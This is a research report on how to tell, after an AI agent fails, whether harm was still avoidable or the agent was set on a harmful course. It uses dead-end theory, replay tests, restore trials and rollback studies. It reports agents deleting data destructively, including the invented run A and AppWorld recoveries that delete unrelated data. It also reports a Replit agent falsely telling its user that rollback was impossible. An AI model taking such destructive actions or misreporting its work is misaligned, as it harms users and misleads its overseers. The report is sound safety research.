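Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, use a definition that fits neither sense. Their annotators studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents and marked in each the decisive error, a later "lock" step after which the agent made no correct recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had passed the decisive error by step 7, the lock by about step 12 and the first visible sign by about step 16.

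Zhao and colleagues say the lock is empirical, meaning that they did not see the agent recover. They do not claim to know that recovery was impossible. But in the abstract they write that errors often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible, which is a stronger claim than the annotations support. Annotators place each lock by reading a single run, so a lock cannot even show that the same agent would usually have failed from that point. In run A, the agent corrects nothing after step 1, so an annotator could reasonably put the lock there, even though the volume and its snapshots still exist.

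Zhao and colleagues test a monitor built on such labels, which uses the first part of a run to predict whether the run has already passed its lock. When it correctly predicts that a run has passed its lock, an operator can conclude that this agent did not recover, but not that stepping in would be useless. In run A, stepping in after step 1 would save everything.

### Active commitments and irreversible changes in TRAJDEBUG

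A method that reads transcripts could in principle separate the two explanations by recording how each error led to the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes close, with a system that reads a failed run and identifies the earliest error responsible for the failure. In a pilot sample of 50 failed runs, 331 of the 381 errors that annotators found did not decide the outcome, and the agent later repaired 205 of those 331.

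A language model first flags steps that conflict with the instructions, with earlier observations or with the agent's own reasoning, quoting the conflicting passages. It then groups flags that concern the same mistake and asks whether the agent later corrected it. Finally, it looks for one of three links between the mistake and the failure:

- an irreversible change, such as submitting a wrong order
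- a "semantic" link, meaning that the mistaken commitment still shows in later steps or in the final state
- a "budget debt", meaning that the agent did correct the mistake, but only after using up more than half of the run

The label "Manifest Active" applies to an error that the agent never corrected and that has either an irreversible or a semantic link. The label therefore groups a false belief that the agent kept acting on with a change that nobody could undo. The irreversible link is close to lock-in, and the semantic link is close to commitment, but the semantic link also covers a violation that persists in the final state.

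Qi and colleagues do not report how many errors fell under each type of link. They tabulate accuracy by benchmark, the kinds of conflict, the phase of the agent's work in which the error arose, and the stage at which their system loses the right answer. They do instruct the model to record the type of link for each error, so anyone with the labelled output could count them.

The only case worked through in detail is one of commitment. A customer asked an airline agent to change a booking and, if a $200 budget allowed, to upgrade it. At step 25 of 49, the agent proposed upgrading only the outbound flight, although the rules required the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. Its attempts failed at payment. It blamed the payment method, and after several retries it handed the customer to a human. Of the four errors that remained as candidate causes, three had a semantic link, one had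 a budget debt, and none had an irreversible link. Until the handover, the agent could have dropped the plan and told the customer that the upgrade was over budget.

The four labels in TRAJDEBUG also do not cover an agent that recognizes its mistake too late, which is the case where the difference between agent and world matters most. Two labels apply to errors that the agent corrected, either with no lasting effect or with a budget debt, and two apply to errors it never corrected. An agent that deleted the volume, read the error log and understood what it had done would have corrected its belief but could not undo the deletion.

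It is hard to tell from a transcript even whether an error is still active. Three annotators in the pilot sorted errors into repaired, persistent and harmless, and their agreement was only 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Finding the earliest decisive error, as Qi and colleagues do, does not separate run A from run B either, because that error is at step 1 in both. They call an error decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting everything afterwards go correctly, would have produced a success.

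### When the agent-relative number is the right one

Shen and colleagues deliberately measure success relative to the agent's policy and step limit. They argue that a program supervising this agent has to identify where this agent lost the task. Their supervisor compares the chance of success if the agent continues with the chance if a fresh run starts with the remaining steps. It restarts when the fresh run's chance is at least 0.10 higher.

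For that decision they are right, and L would be the wrong quantity. If the agent succeeds in 2% of continuations and a fresh run would succeed in 40%, it does not matter that some sequence of commands could still make the current run succeed, because this agent will almost never find it. In calculations from the measured curves, restarting by this rule raised expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while waiting for the certified point of no return raised it to 0.53. The calculation assumes that the supervisor never interrupts a run that was going to succeed. It also predicted 45% success for the fresh attempts described earlier, which was slightly too high. They succeeded 39% of the time, which was still better than continuing.

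The rule works because a restart in that study resets the environment as well as the agent's context. The new run begins in a fresh container, with the repository as it was before the agent touched it. Qi and colleagues also reset the environment when they feed their diagnoses back to an agent and rerun failed tasks. Average success rose from 78% to 89%, but each rerun began with the simulated airline or shop in its starting state. A successful second attempt therefore doesn't show whether the first could still have been rescued.

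Nobody can restart a live storage provider in this way. An operator can start a new agent with an empty context, but it will begin in the environment the old agent left. After step 1 of run A, this works because the volume and snapshots are intact and the false note is gone, so the probability of harm returns to 0.10. After step 1 of run B, the new agent finds the job already running, and the probability stays at 0.90.

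H was 0.90 in both runs when the operator had to decide. To choose well, the operator needs to know how likely harm is if a fresh agent starts in the current world, and resampling the old agent does not measure that. (Which quantity bears on the cause of the harm is a separate question.)

The same limit applies to an alarm that sounds when H reaches 0.90. In run A, it gives a supervisor two more steps to stop the agent before the volume is gone. In run B, it sounds after the launch, when the supervisor can only wait for the job to finish.

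## Testing whether a safe outcome is still possible

An investigator has to estimate L to find out whether harm is still avoidable. Otsubo defines dead ends for one policy, dead ends for every policy, and attention states, from which at least one policy is certain to fail. Every state in run A is an attention state, because there is always some agent that would delete everything. Only the state in which both the volume and the snapshots are gone is a dead end for every policy.

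Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define dead ends by the best achievable chance of success. For a state s, P*(s) is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the goal, and s is a dead end if P*(s) = 0. The smallest achievable probability of failure is 1 − P*(s). If harm means failing to reach the goal,

L(s) = 1 − P*(s)

### Dead ends in intensive care

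*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for dead ends in the hospital records of patients with sepsis. A medical dead end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, so L = 1. In a rescue state, recovery is certain if doctors choose the right treatment at every step, so L = 0, but a wrong treatment can take the patient out of that state.

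Fatemi and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward or the least penalty. The only penalty is 1, for death, so the smallest expected penalty from a state equals L, the smallest achievable probability of death. Since nobody may experiment on patients to learn this, they used the records of 19,611 patients, three quarters of them to train the program and most of the rest to test it. At each step there were 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs.

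The warning flags measure something weaker than L. L depends on the best treatment available, but the flags on a patient's state use the median of the 25 treatments, because estimates for treatments that doctors rarely gave can be badly wrong. A red flag also requires only an estimated 25% risk of death. Fatemi and colleagues report that, by this standard, 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead end up to 48 hours earlier. Some of them may still have had a good option, since around the time of a patient's first flag, the safest fifth of treatments scored clearly better than the ones doctors gave. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends.

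### Working backwards through four states

When the possible states and actions are few and known, an investigator can calculate L exactly by starting at the end and working backwards. At the end, L is 1 if the data is gone and 0 if it survives. At any earlier state,

L(s) = min over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · L(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. For each action, the sum is the average of L over the states that might follow, and the minimum is the value for the best action. H follows the same rule, except that it replaces the minimum with an average over actions, weighted by how often this agent would choose each one in its current context.

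For run A, suppose the operator can restore a snapshot if the agent asks. Suppose also that the provider erases a deleted volume's snapshots at midnight, and there is time for only one restore before then. The data survives past midnight only if a live volume holds it.

| What exists before midnight | Best action | L if restores always work | L if one restore in five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and snapshots | Leave both alone | 0 | 0 |
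| Volume only | Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshots only | Ask for a restore | 0 | 0.2 |
| Neither | None helps | 1 | 1 |

The value 0.2 is the average over the two possible results of the restore, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1. Doing nothing would give 1, so asking for the restore is the best action.

In run A, the agent deletes the snapshots first, which adds nothing to L, and lock-in comes when it deletes the volume. If it ran the same two commands in reverse order, deleting the volume would raise L from 0 to 0.2, and deleting the snapshots would then raise it to 1. L depends on the order of the commands and also on how the provider stores its copies. At PocketOS, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so one command removed both.

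The deadline makes this calculation easy because there is always a last step to start from. Without a deadline, the calculation can settle on a wrong answer, as Kolobov and colleagues describe. When neither the volume nor the snapshots exist, the agent can only wait, and waiting leads back to the same state. The equation then reduces to L = L, which any number satisfies, so a program that started from the guess L = 0 would never correct it. Kolobov and colleagues add a step that detects such traps and revises their values, and they prove that their method reaches the right answer from any starting guess.

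L can also be high because of chance, without any lock-in. Fatemi and colleagues show this by splitting the smallest achievable probability of death after a treatment into the chance that the treatment kills the patient or leads straight to a dead end, and the chance that the patient later dies despite the best possible care. Deleting the volume while the snapshots survive doesn't lead to a dead end, but it leaves a 0.2 chance of loss, all of it from the unreliable restore. Deleting the snapshots afterwards is certain to lead to a dead end. In run B, chance also explains the high L after the first step, since the storage job may still leave the data intact.

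### Looking for backups and undo routes

Most real systems have too many states for such a table, and nobody knows all the probabilities. An investigator can instead gather evidence about L from four kinds of test, listed roughly in order of effort: inspect the backups and undo routes, replay a known repair, have stronger agents or human experts search for a way to reach a safe outcome, and argue from the structure of the system.

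In an inspection, the investigator first lists every copy of the data, along with its creation date, its location, and who can restore it. The investigator then restores one copy to a separate location and checks its contents, because an untested backup may be empty or damaged.

In July 2025, an agent on the Replit platform deleted a database and wrongly said that rollback was impossible, which shows why an agent's own statement can't replace a test of whether a safe outcome is still possible. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, reproduces a post by Jason Lemkin, the founder whose database was deleted. He wrote that the agent had also claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, and that the rollback then worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Fortune (2025) reports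 that Lemkin recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. The evidence comes mainly from Lemkin's own posts, but he was complaining about the product and had little reason to invent a recovery.

According to the same documentation, a rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so an escape that saves the data can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with small text files. After an agent edited a file, a second person changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the second person's work in all four test files. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. An investigator should decide before the test whether an escape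 with such side effects counts as safe.

Two schemes from 2026 sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Zhai and colleagues proposed four classes in April, and Waghmare and Sufi proposed five in November, numbered R0 to R4.

| April classes | November classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (changes nothing in the world) | R0, no effect | Reading a file |
| Reversible | R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
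| Compensable | R2, compensable | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
| No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Deleting a database that only the provider's staff can restore |
| Irreversible | R4, irreversible | Deleting unique data that has no backup |

Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no planner or better model can fully satisfy the user. They treat this as a fact about the available actions, so it is a claim about L. But they also count how many of a task's tools are reversible before the run begins, which gives each tool a fixed class. That doesn't work for run A, where deleting the volume is reversible only while the snapshots exist.

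Waghmare and Sufi take more of the situation into account when defining the class. They count an action as restorable only if it meets three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or program acting can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A snapshot that only the provider can reach meets the first condition but not the second, which is why the November scheme needs R3.

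These classes can guide where to look, but they are weaker evidence than a trial restore. Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts a general database update in R4, yet in their tests, saving the old values beforehand was enough to reverse the update, even after someone had changed another row. The registry puts a git commit in R1, but its documented undo failed to restore part of the state when the commit completed a merge. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, the ratings matched the registry in only 75 cases.

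Whether a recovery attempt succeeds can also depend on the method. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text in a plain text box. Opening the page again from its address gave an empty box in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the closed tab restored the text exactly in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. An investigator who tried only the address would have wrongly concluded that the text was lost in Chromium and Firefox.

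### Replaying a known repair

An investigator who has a sequence of actions known to achieve a good outcome can apply it after each step of a failed run to see when it stops working. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) did this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders for a simulated customer. The benchmark supplies reference actions for each task and measures success by the final contents of the database.

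The researchers first applied the reference actions to a fresh database and recorded a hash of the result. For each failed run, they rebuilt the database after each step, applied the remaining reference actions, and compared hashes. If the hashes matched before a step but not after it, that step had made the goal unreachable using the remaining reference actions. The test needs no model because the same actions always change the database in the same way.

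Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11.1%) contained such a step. In the other 530, the reference actions could still have produced the right database at every point, including the end. Most of these agents had stopped early, often by handing the customer to a human. If anyone was permitted to continue from there, L was 0 when the run ended. If the hand-over closed the case permanently, the agent could still have avoided failure until it handed the customer over.

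The share varied widely between tasks and agents. Naagarajan and Streif later ran similar tests on τ²-bench, a newer benchmark whose telecom tasks let both the agent and the customer change the environment.

| Tasks | Agent | Failed runs | Runs with a step that defeated the reference repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| τ-bench retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
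| τ²-bench retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |

The overall figure of 11.1% is low partly because three quarters of the failures came from the retail tasks. The figure also depends on the agent. In a smaller set of τ-bench airline runs, Llama-3.1-8B had such a step in 35.3% of its 34 failures, while Mistral-24B had none in 30. An agent that fails by doing nothing leaves the database intact, so these percentages reflect how agents fail as well as how forgiving the environment is. The two benchmarks also check success differently, which may explain part of the gap between them.

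Before using the τ²-bench results, Naagarajan and Streif checked whether their test matched the benchmark's own evaluation of complete runs. It did in 100 of 100 telecom runs and 116 of 120 retail runs. It matched in only 80 of 100 airline runs, and they left the airline tasks out.

In a deterministic environment, a successful replay is strong evidence that a safe outcome was still possible, because it shows a way to reach one. A failed replay is much weaker evidence that none was possible, because it tests only one repair. Suppose an agent books the wrong flight. The reference actions book the right one but never cancel the wrong one, because their writer did not expect that mistake. The replay then fails, although a competent agent would cancel the first booking and continue. Even that repair might fail the hash test if the database keeps a record of cancelled bookings, although the customer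 would have the right flight. The 66 runs are therefore an upper bound on how many were locked in, and some of them probably were not.

The study also shows that a "decisive step" label can easily be mistaken for a point of no return. When no step had made the repair fail, the benchmark by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. Always naming the last step therefore scored between 67% and 96% on the task sets where most failures were of this kind. In failures with a verified decisive step, that step came on average 42% of the way through the run, and rules based only on position did no better than chance.

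Naagarajan and Streif's results on coding tasks are harder to use. They report that 15 of 198 failed runs (7.6%) reached a state where the code failed its tests even after the reference repair. But they also write that the same rule located a decisive step in 120 of the 198, and they do not explain the difference. A looser rule, which requires only that the reference patch still applies, gives 52.4%, although a looser rule for success should leave fewer runs beyond repair. Until someone explains these figures, they are poor evidence of how often coding agents reach a dead end.

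### Searching for an escape

When nobody has a repair ready, an investigator can restore the run at the step in question and ask others to save the data. A stronger agent, a fresh copy of the same agent and an experienced database administrator will try different things. Each should start from a separate copy of the restored state, because a failed attempt may destroy what the next one needs. Each should also be told what to protect, because an agent that receives only the original request to free disk space may repeat the original mistake.

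Any one of these attempts can lower the estimate of L, because for any permitted policy π,

L(t) ≤ the probability of harm if π takes over at step t

A single reliable escape therefore refutes lock-in, however many other attempts fail. After step 1 of run A, a fresh agent without the wrong note loses the data 10% of the time, so L is at most 0.10. An administrator who leaves the volume alone brings that limit down to 0. The original agent's H stays at 0.90 throughout, because none of this changes what that agent would do. (An agent may well ignore a repair that is available to it, which calls for a separate test.)

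The escape has to be reliable, because a search for the best of many attempts also finds the luckiest. Suppose that an investigator collects 20 repair plans and runs each one four times. Suppose too that every plan loses the data half the time, and that nothing better exists, so L is 0.5. A plan survives four runs with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. The probability that at least one of the 20 plans looks perfectly safe is

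1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

In nearly three out of four searches, the investigator would find a plan with no losses and might conclude that L is close to 0. Adding more plans makes this mistake more likely, because with 50 plans the probability of finding one with no losses rises to about 0.96.

To avoid this selection problem, the investigator can choose a plan using the first results and then retest it from fresh copies of the restored state, ignoring the runs that led to the choice. A plan that fails half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding in all ten new runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 new runs without a failure. If the chosen plan fails its retest and the investigator moves on to the next, the selection problem returns, so later retests should be stricter. In a deterministic environment, one faithful replay is enough.

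### Arguing that no escape exists

Failed searches do not prove lock-in, no matter how many. When the original agent causes harm in 24 out of 24 continuations, the count sets a lower limit on H because each continuation is a random draw from that agent's behaviour. But nobody can draw at random from everything a person or program might do, so 20 failed repairs show only that those 20 methods do not work, and a method that none of the experts knew about may still work.

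To put a lower limit on L, an investigator needs an argument that covers every permitted continuation. The calculation for the four-state table is one such argument, because it considers every action in every state. For a larger system, the argument is usually about information. If no copy of the data survives, nor anything that could be used to rebuild it, no sequence of commands will restore it.

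For run A after step 3, the investigator would list every place where the data might still exist, including replicas, exported files, transaction logs, a developer's laptop and the provider's own backups. For each place, the investigator must show that the data was never there, that it is gone, or that nobody whose help counts can reach it in time. The argument for lock-in fails if the list leaves out even one place. Grigorev's account showed no snapshot, so a list based on what he could see would have supported lock-in, but Amazon's staff would have refuted that conclusion a day later.

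Sometimes a short argument is enough to show that a safe outcome is no longer possible. If the harm is that outsiders learn something confidential, deleting the message does not make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every deliberate disclosure in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored message. Access controls can also quickly settle the narrower question of what the agent can do on its own. If its credentials do not allow it to restore a snapshot, a clever prompt or longer plan will not let it do so unless it can find other credentials or a flaw in the controls.

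The conclusion is only as reliable as the description of the system. Anyone who claims lock-in should therefore state their assumptions, such as "the provider keeps no copies", in a form that someone else can check.

### Who may act, with what knowledge and by when

L is undefined until the investigator specifies which continuations count. For example, in one state the volume is gone but the snapshots remain, and one in five restores fails. The agent cannot restore anything itself, but it can message the operator.

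| Whose actions count, and how much time there is | L |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's own storage commands | 1 |
| The agent and the operator, with time for one restore | 0.2 |
| The agent and the operator, with time for two independent restores | 0.04 |
| The agent and an operator who reads the message after midnight | 1 |

The storage is the same in all of these rows. Allowing more people, tools or time can lower L but can never raise it, because every course of action that was available before is still available. Investigators can therefore strengthen a claim that an escape exists by showing that it works under narrow permissions, since it then works under wider ones too. For a claim of lock-in, they can show that it holds even with generous help and plenty of time.

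Whether a safe outcome is still possible can depend as much on what the agent knows as on what it is permitted to do. Suppose two snapshots remain, one is corrupted, and there is time to restore only one. Restoring the sound snapshot always works, so L is 0 if the agent knows which one it is. If the agent cannot tell them apart and has no way to check, L is 0.5. If a quick check would identify the sound one, L is 0 again, because running the check is part of the best continuation.

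The reference replays in the airline and shop tasks use the benchmark's own answers, so they show what the database still allowed, but not whether an agent with only the customer's messages could have found the same actions. What the database still allowed is the right standard for deciding whether a loss is permanent, because people can bring in outside knowledge after the run. A test of what the agent could reasonably have done should use only continuations based on what the agent knew or could have found out in time.

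For the Replit deletion, the answer depends on the standard. The data was recoverable with the user's help, because a rollback existed and he was free to use it. Whether the agent could have recovered it alone depends on whether it could start a rollback, which is unclear from the press accounts. The agent's false belief about the rollback does not make L equal to 1, because the documentation described the feature, and an agent able to read that page could have corrected the belief. An investigator who counted only actions consistent with that belief would have mistaken the effect of the agent's error for a property of the database.

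The investigator should decide which continuations are permitted before running any test, because that choice can change the answer from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the investigator could include the provider's support desk only when a recovery is convenient. Where several choices are reasonable, the investigator can report L for each. In the case above, the operator would learn that the agent could not save the data on its own, that one message before midnight would give it an 80% chance of doing so, and that the same message the next morning would be useless.

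## Testing whether the agent would still choose the harmful course

After step 3 of run A, H and L are both 1 whether or not the agent has understood its mistake. To find out, the investigator has to put the agent in an environment where a better choice would save the data and see what it does.

### Crossing two contexts with two world states

The crossed test resamples the agent in all four combinations of two contexts and two world states. The recorded context contains the suspect reasoning, and the neutral context omits it but keeps the same instructions, tools and task. The recorded world state is taken from the step in question, and the restored world state from a point when a safe outcome was still possible.

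For run A, the neutral context is the operator's request on its own, and the restored state has the live volume and its snapshots. For run B, the restored state has both of these and no storage job running. With the invented rates used so far, testing after step 3 would give these results:

| Context | World state | Data lost, run A | Data lost, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 1.00 | 1.00 |
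| Neutral | Recorded | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recorded, cut back to match the restored state | Restored | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neutral | Restored | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the recorded state, removing the wrong note makes no difference. This is consistent with lock-in but does not prove it, because a safe outcome may exist even if a search fails to find one.

In the restored state, run A's agent loses the data in 90% of continuations with its note and in 10% without it. Only the context differs, so the note accounts for the gap of 80 percentage points. With 24 continuations in each condition, the investigator would expect about 22 losses with the note and 2 without it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

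Restoring the data while leaving the note in place lowers the loss rate only from 1.00 to 0.90. An operator who recovered the volume and let the same agent continue from its note would probably lose the data again.

The remaining 0.10 comes from fresh agents that write the same wrong note. If the neutral context had also produced losses of 0.90, the agent would still meet the definition of commitment, but the cause would be the model, its instructions or the task, and deleting the note would not help.

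In run B, the agent launched the job without first writing down any mistaken belief. Its record up to that point contains only the operator's request, which is also the neutral context, so both cells give 0.10. The agent took a bad risk that it usually avoids. The two runs had identical resampled curves but differ by 0.80 in one cell.

### When the context no longer matches the world

The test goes wrong if the investigator restores run A's volume but leaves the whole record in place. The agent then reads its own delete commands and the provider's confirmations, although the volume exists again. It would probably report the job done and stop. The data would survive, so the investigator might conclude that the agent had changed its mind, when it still holds the belief that led to the deletion.

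Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such mismatches in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps backed by a database. They froze an agent just after its first successful change to the data, then independently varied whether the receipt in its context reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, continued from each combination, for a total of 1,040 continuations. The table gives the share that completed the whole task.

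| Receipt in the context | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The two truthful combinations had similar results, 45% and 49%. A false success receipt lowered the result by 17 points, and a false failure receipt lowered it by 10. Six of the eight models eventually tested showed the same interaction at the strict 97.5% level.

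As well as being true, the failure message stated that no data had changed, which may explain part of the effect. The experiment also measured task success rather than harm. But a deletion receipt left in place after the volume is restored contradicts the environment, just as a success receipt does when the change never happened, so an investigator should expect it to distort the count.

Agents that work through a screen make similar mistakes. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that was changing a font when an imperfect restoration left a terminal window covering the menu. The agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open.

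One remedy is to cut the later record, as in the table for runs A and B. Context and world then come from the same point, and the third cell for run A is H after step 1. But this tests whether the agent was committed at that point, not whether it still is. If the agent read the error log after step 3 and understood its mistake, cutting the record removes that understanding, and the test still gives 0.90.

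The other remedy is to keep the whole record and tell the agent that the volume and its snapshots have been restored. An agent that had learned from the error log should now leave them alone, while one that still trusted its note would delete them again. Only this version of the test distinguishes between the two locked-in cases described at the start of this report.

A notice can also change the agent's choice. For example, "The operator has restored the volume after its accidental deletion" reveals that the deletion was a mistake. A plain list of the current volumes and snapshots, with the time, reveals less. The investigator should put the same notice in the neutral context so that any hint affects both sides of the comparison.

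Even a notice with no useful content can affect an agent's performance. When Pakhomov and colleagues added one in a separate collection on AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose by 6.7 points. A similar notice had no clear effect on their other benchmark.

### Making the neutral context

Removing a mistake from the record is safer than rewriting it as a success. On AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a plan by looking up the right value for each slot, Pakhomov and colleagues collected 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. When they rewrote the agent's action to show the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of target slots that ended up correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the original error and added a truthful note giving the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

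For run A, a neutral context that showed a successful clean-up and an intact database would be worse than no history. The agent would have no reason to look for anything it could still save, so the harm could seem more certain than it was.

The drawback of an empty context is that it also throws away what the agent got right. Bang and colleagues restarted a computer-use agent, EvoCUA-32B, from various points in runs it had failed. Restarting just before the first error, or even from a random earlier step, worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had few attempts. If run A's agent had spent twenty steps learning how the storage system worked before writing its note, the neutral context should keep those steps and omit only the note and whatever the agent built on it.

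### Rollback systems that keep a lesson

Some recovery systems already restore the environment to an earlier state while keeping part of the agent's experience. They implement the restored-state half of the test, but with a corrected context instead of the recorded one. In *AgentRewind*, the agent chooses the checkpoint and writes a message for the restored context, listing hypotheses that turned out false and strategies worth trying.

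*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter limits on what the agent may remember after a rollback. The memory holds the task's objective, general knowledge about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes only from the restored checkpoint. If the agent found a key in an abandoned attempt, the memory may record where the key was but not that the agent now has it. This rule is designed to prevent the mismatch described above.

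They also tested the parts separately on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. An ordinary agent completed 67.89% of tasks. Keeping a reflection without restoring the world raised this to 70.48%, restoring the world without the reflection raised it to 69.37%, and doing both raised it to 76.75%. The separate gains of about 2.6 and 1.5 points could be noise, and the ordinary agent also lacked the reviewer that decides when to roll back. Still, this pattern would be expected if an agent often repeats its mistake when only the world is restored, and cannot work around all of the damage when it only keeps the reflection.

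An investigator can borrow their rule for keeping stale claims out of the context, but not the lesson from the failure analysis, because that lesson is meant to change what the agent does next and the test is meant to measure what the agent would do without it. In run A, the notice can list the volume, but it can't include the fact that the volume holds the live database. The agent was missing that fact, so supplying it would make this a different experiment.

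### Settled choice or inability

An agent that loses the data in 90% of continuations may be set on deleting the volume, or it may be unable to find the safe course. Both count as commitment, but they need different fixes. If the agent lacks a fact, it needs better information. If it has the fact and deletes the volume anyway, it needs a different model or a firm block on deletion.

To tell whether the agent is committed to harm or its environment no longer permits a safe outcome, the investigator can restore it to a state where a safe outcome is still possible, keep the recorded context, and add one kind of help at a time.

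| What the investigator adds | If harm falls | If harm stays high |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact, such as when the database last wrote to the volume | The agent lacked information that it was ready to use | The agent disregards the fact, or lacks something else as well |
| A repair tool, such as a command that restores snapshots | The agent had no means of repair | The agent sees nothing to repair, or cannot use the tool |
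| More steps | The agent was running out of time | Time was not the main obstacle |
| A stronger agent with the same context | A safe course was within reach of a better model | The context misleads the stronger model too, or the safe course is hard to find |

Run A's agent could be told that the database had written to the volume a minute ago. If losses then fell from 0.90 to 0.05, ignorance would explain most of the danger. If they stayed at 0.90, a settled choice would be more likely. Adding everything at once might save the data without showing which addition was needed, so the investigator should start with single additions and try pairs if none of them helps. A restore command, for example, is useless to an agent that does not know it has deleted the wrong thing.

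Replacing the agent is the hardest change to interpret, because a stronger model may differ in caution as well as in skill. Weaker models can also fail in different ways. In the AppWorld experiment, GPT-4o-mini repeated the database request in more than half of its continuations for every combination of receipt and world.

On AgentCE-Bench, giving the model the correct value helped more than pointing out the mistake. A note that identified the wrong action and value without giving the right one had no clear effect. A note with only the right value raised the share of correct slots by 11.7 points over the unedited record, and the full note, which contained both, raised it by 16.5. This looks more like missing information than stubbornness. However, the models that continued these runs had not made the original mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about how firmly an agent holds to its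 own error.

The 24-step limit may also have contributed. In the main experiment on that benchmark, 71% of continuations used all 24 steps, and Pakhomov and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a higher limit.

### Asking an agent to go back

Bang and colleagues compared what agents do after an error when left to themselves with what they do when told to undo it. They collected successful runs on two desktop benchmarks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, replayed each run several times, and kept only those that succeeded every time. They returned the agent to a point partway through a run, let it go off course by one or five steps, and then allowed it at most ten steps to recover. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier state and the rest of the original actions still completed the task.

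In the implicit condition the agent carried on with the task, while in the explicit condition it had instructions to return to the earlier state and a picture of it. Recovery succeeded more often in the explicit condition, by an average of 17.86 percentage points. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the comparison, recovered less than 1% of the time on its own. The agents' stated reasoning in the implicit condition looked little like an attempt to recover. Bang and colleagues conclude that the ability to recover is "latent rather than absent".

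That conclusion holds for the general-purpose models, which gained most from the instructions, but it does not imply that the agents had refused to recover. The instructions gave the agents both a goal and a description of the target, so the experiment cannot show which of the two they had lacked. The scoring also required a return to the earlier state, so it would have counted an agent that repaired its mistake another way as a failure.

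Even with instructions, no model recovered every time, and the effect on whole tasks was small. With recovery added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Giving an agent a recovery procedure doesn't guarantee a safer run, because an agent that recovers badly can add new errors to the original one.

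### Harmful recoveries in AppWorld

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (November 2026) examines errors that arose naturally in recorded runs. AppWorld agents write blocks of code that make several changes, such as adding an item to a cart, saving an address and placing an order. If the third command fails, the first two have already taken effect, but the agent sees an error and often rewrites the block and runs it from the beginning.

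The researchers drew 200 such episodes from runs by ten models and used database snapshots to confirm that the failed block had changed something. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 were followed by a harmful recovery. Weighting the sample to match the full collection gives a harmful recovery rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In 4 it deleted data unrelated to the task, such as items in the shopping cart before the run began, and in 6 it made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. All 30 violations remained when the runs ended.

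The count includes only what each agent did after the failed block, so the agent could have avoided the added harm by stopping there. L for this harm was therefore 0 when the recovery began. The researchers observed each recovery once and did not resample it, so this result does not establish that the agents were committed to harm. They also do not claim that the partial failure caused all of the harm, because an agent may order the wrong product through ordinary bad planning. One configuration of the model gpt-oss-20b accounted for 77 of the 143 cases, and only 9 of the 200 episodes came from models released in 2026.

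In a small follow-up, the researchers replayed 17 selected episodes up to the failed block and let gpt-oss-20b continue with and without a tool that could have prevented the repeats. The tool let the agent attach an identifier to each operation, and a second call with the same identifier would return the earlier result without acting again. Without the tool, 6 of the 17 continuations were harmful, compared with 5 with it. When the researchers also blocked every change made outside the tool, 7 were harmful.

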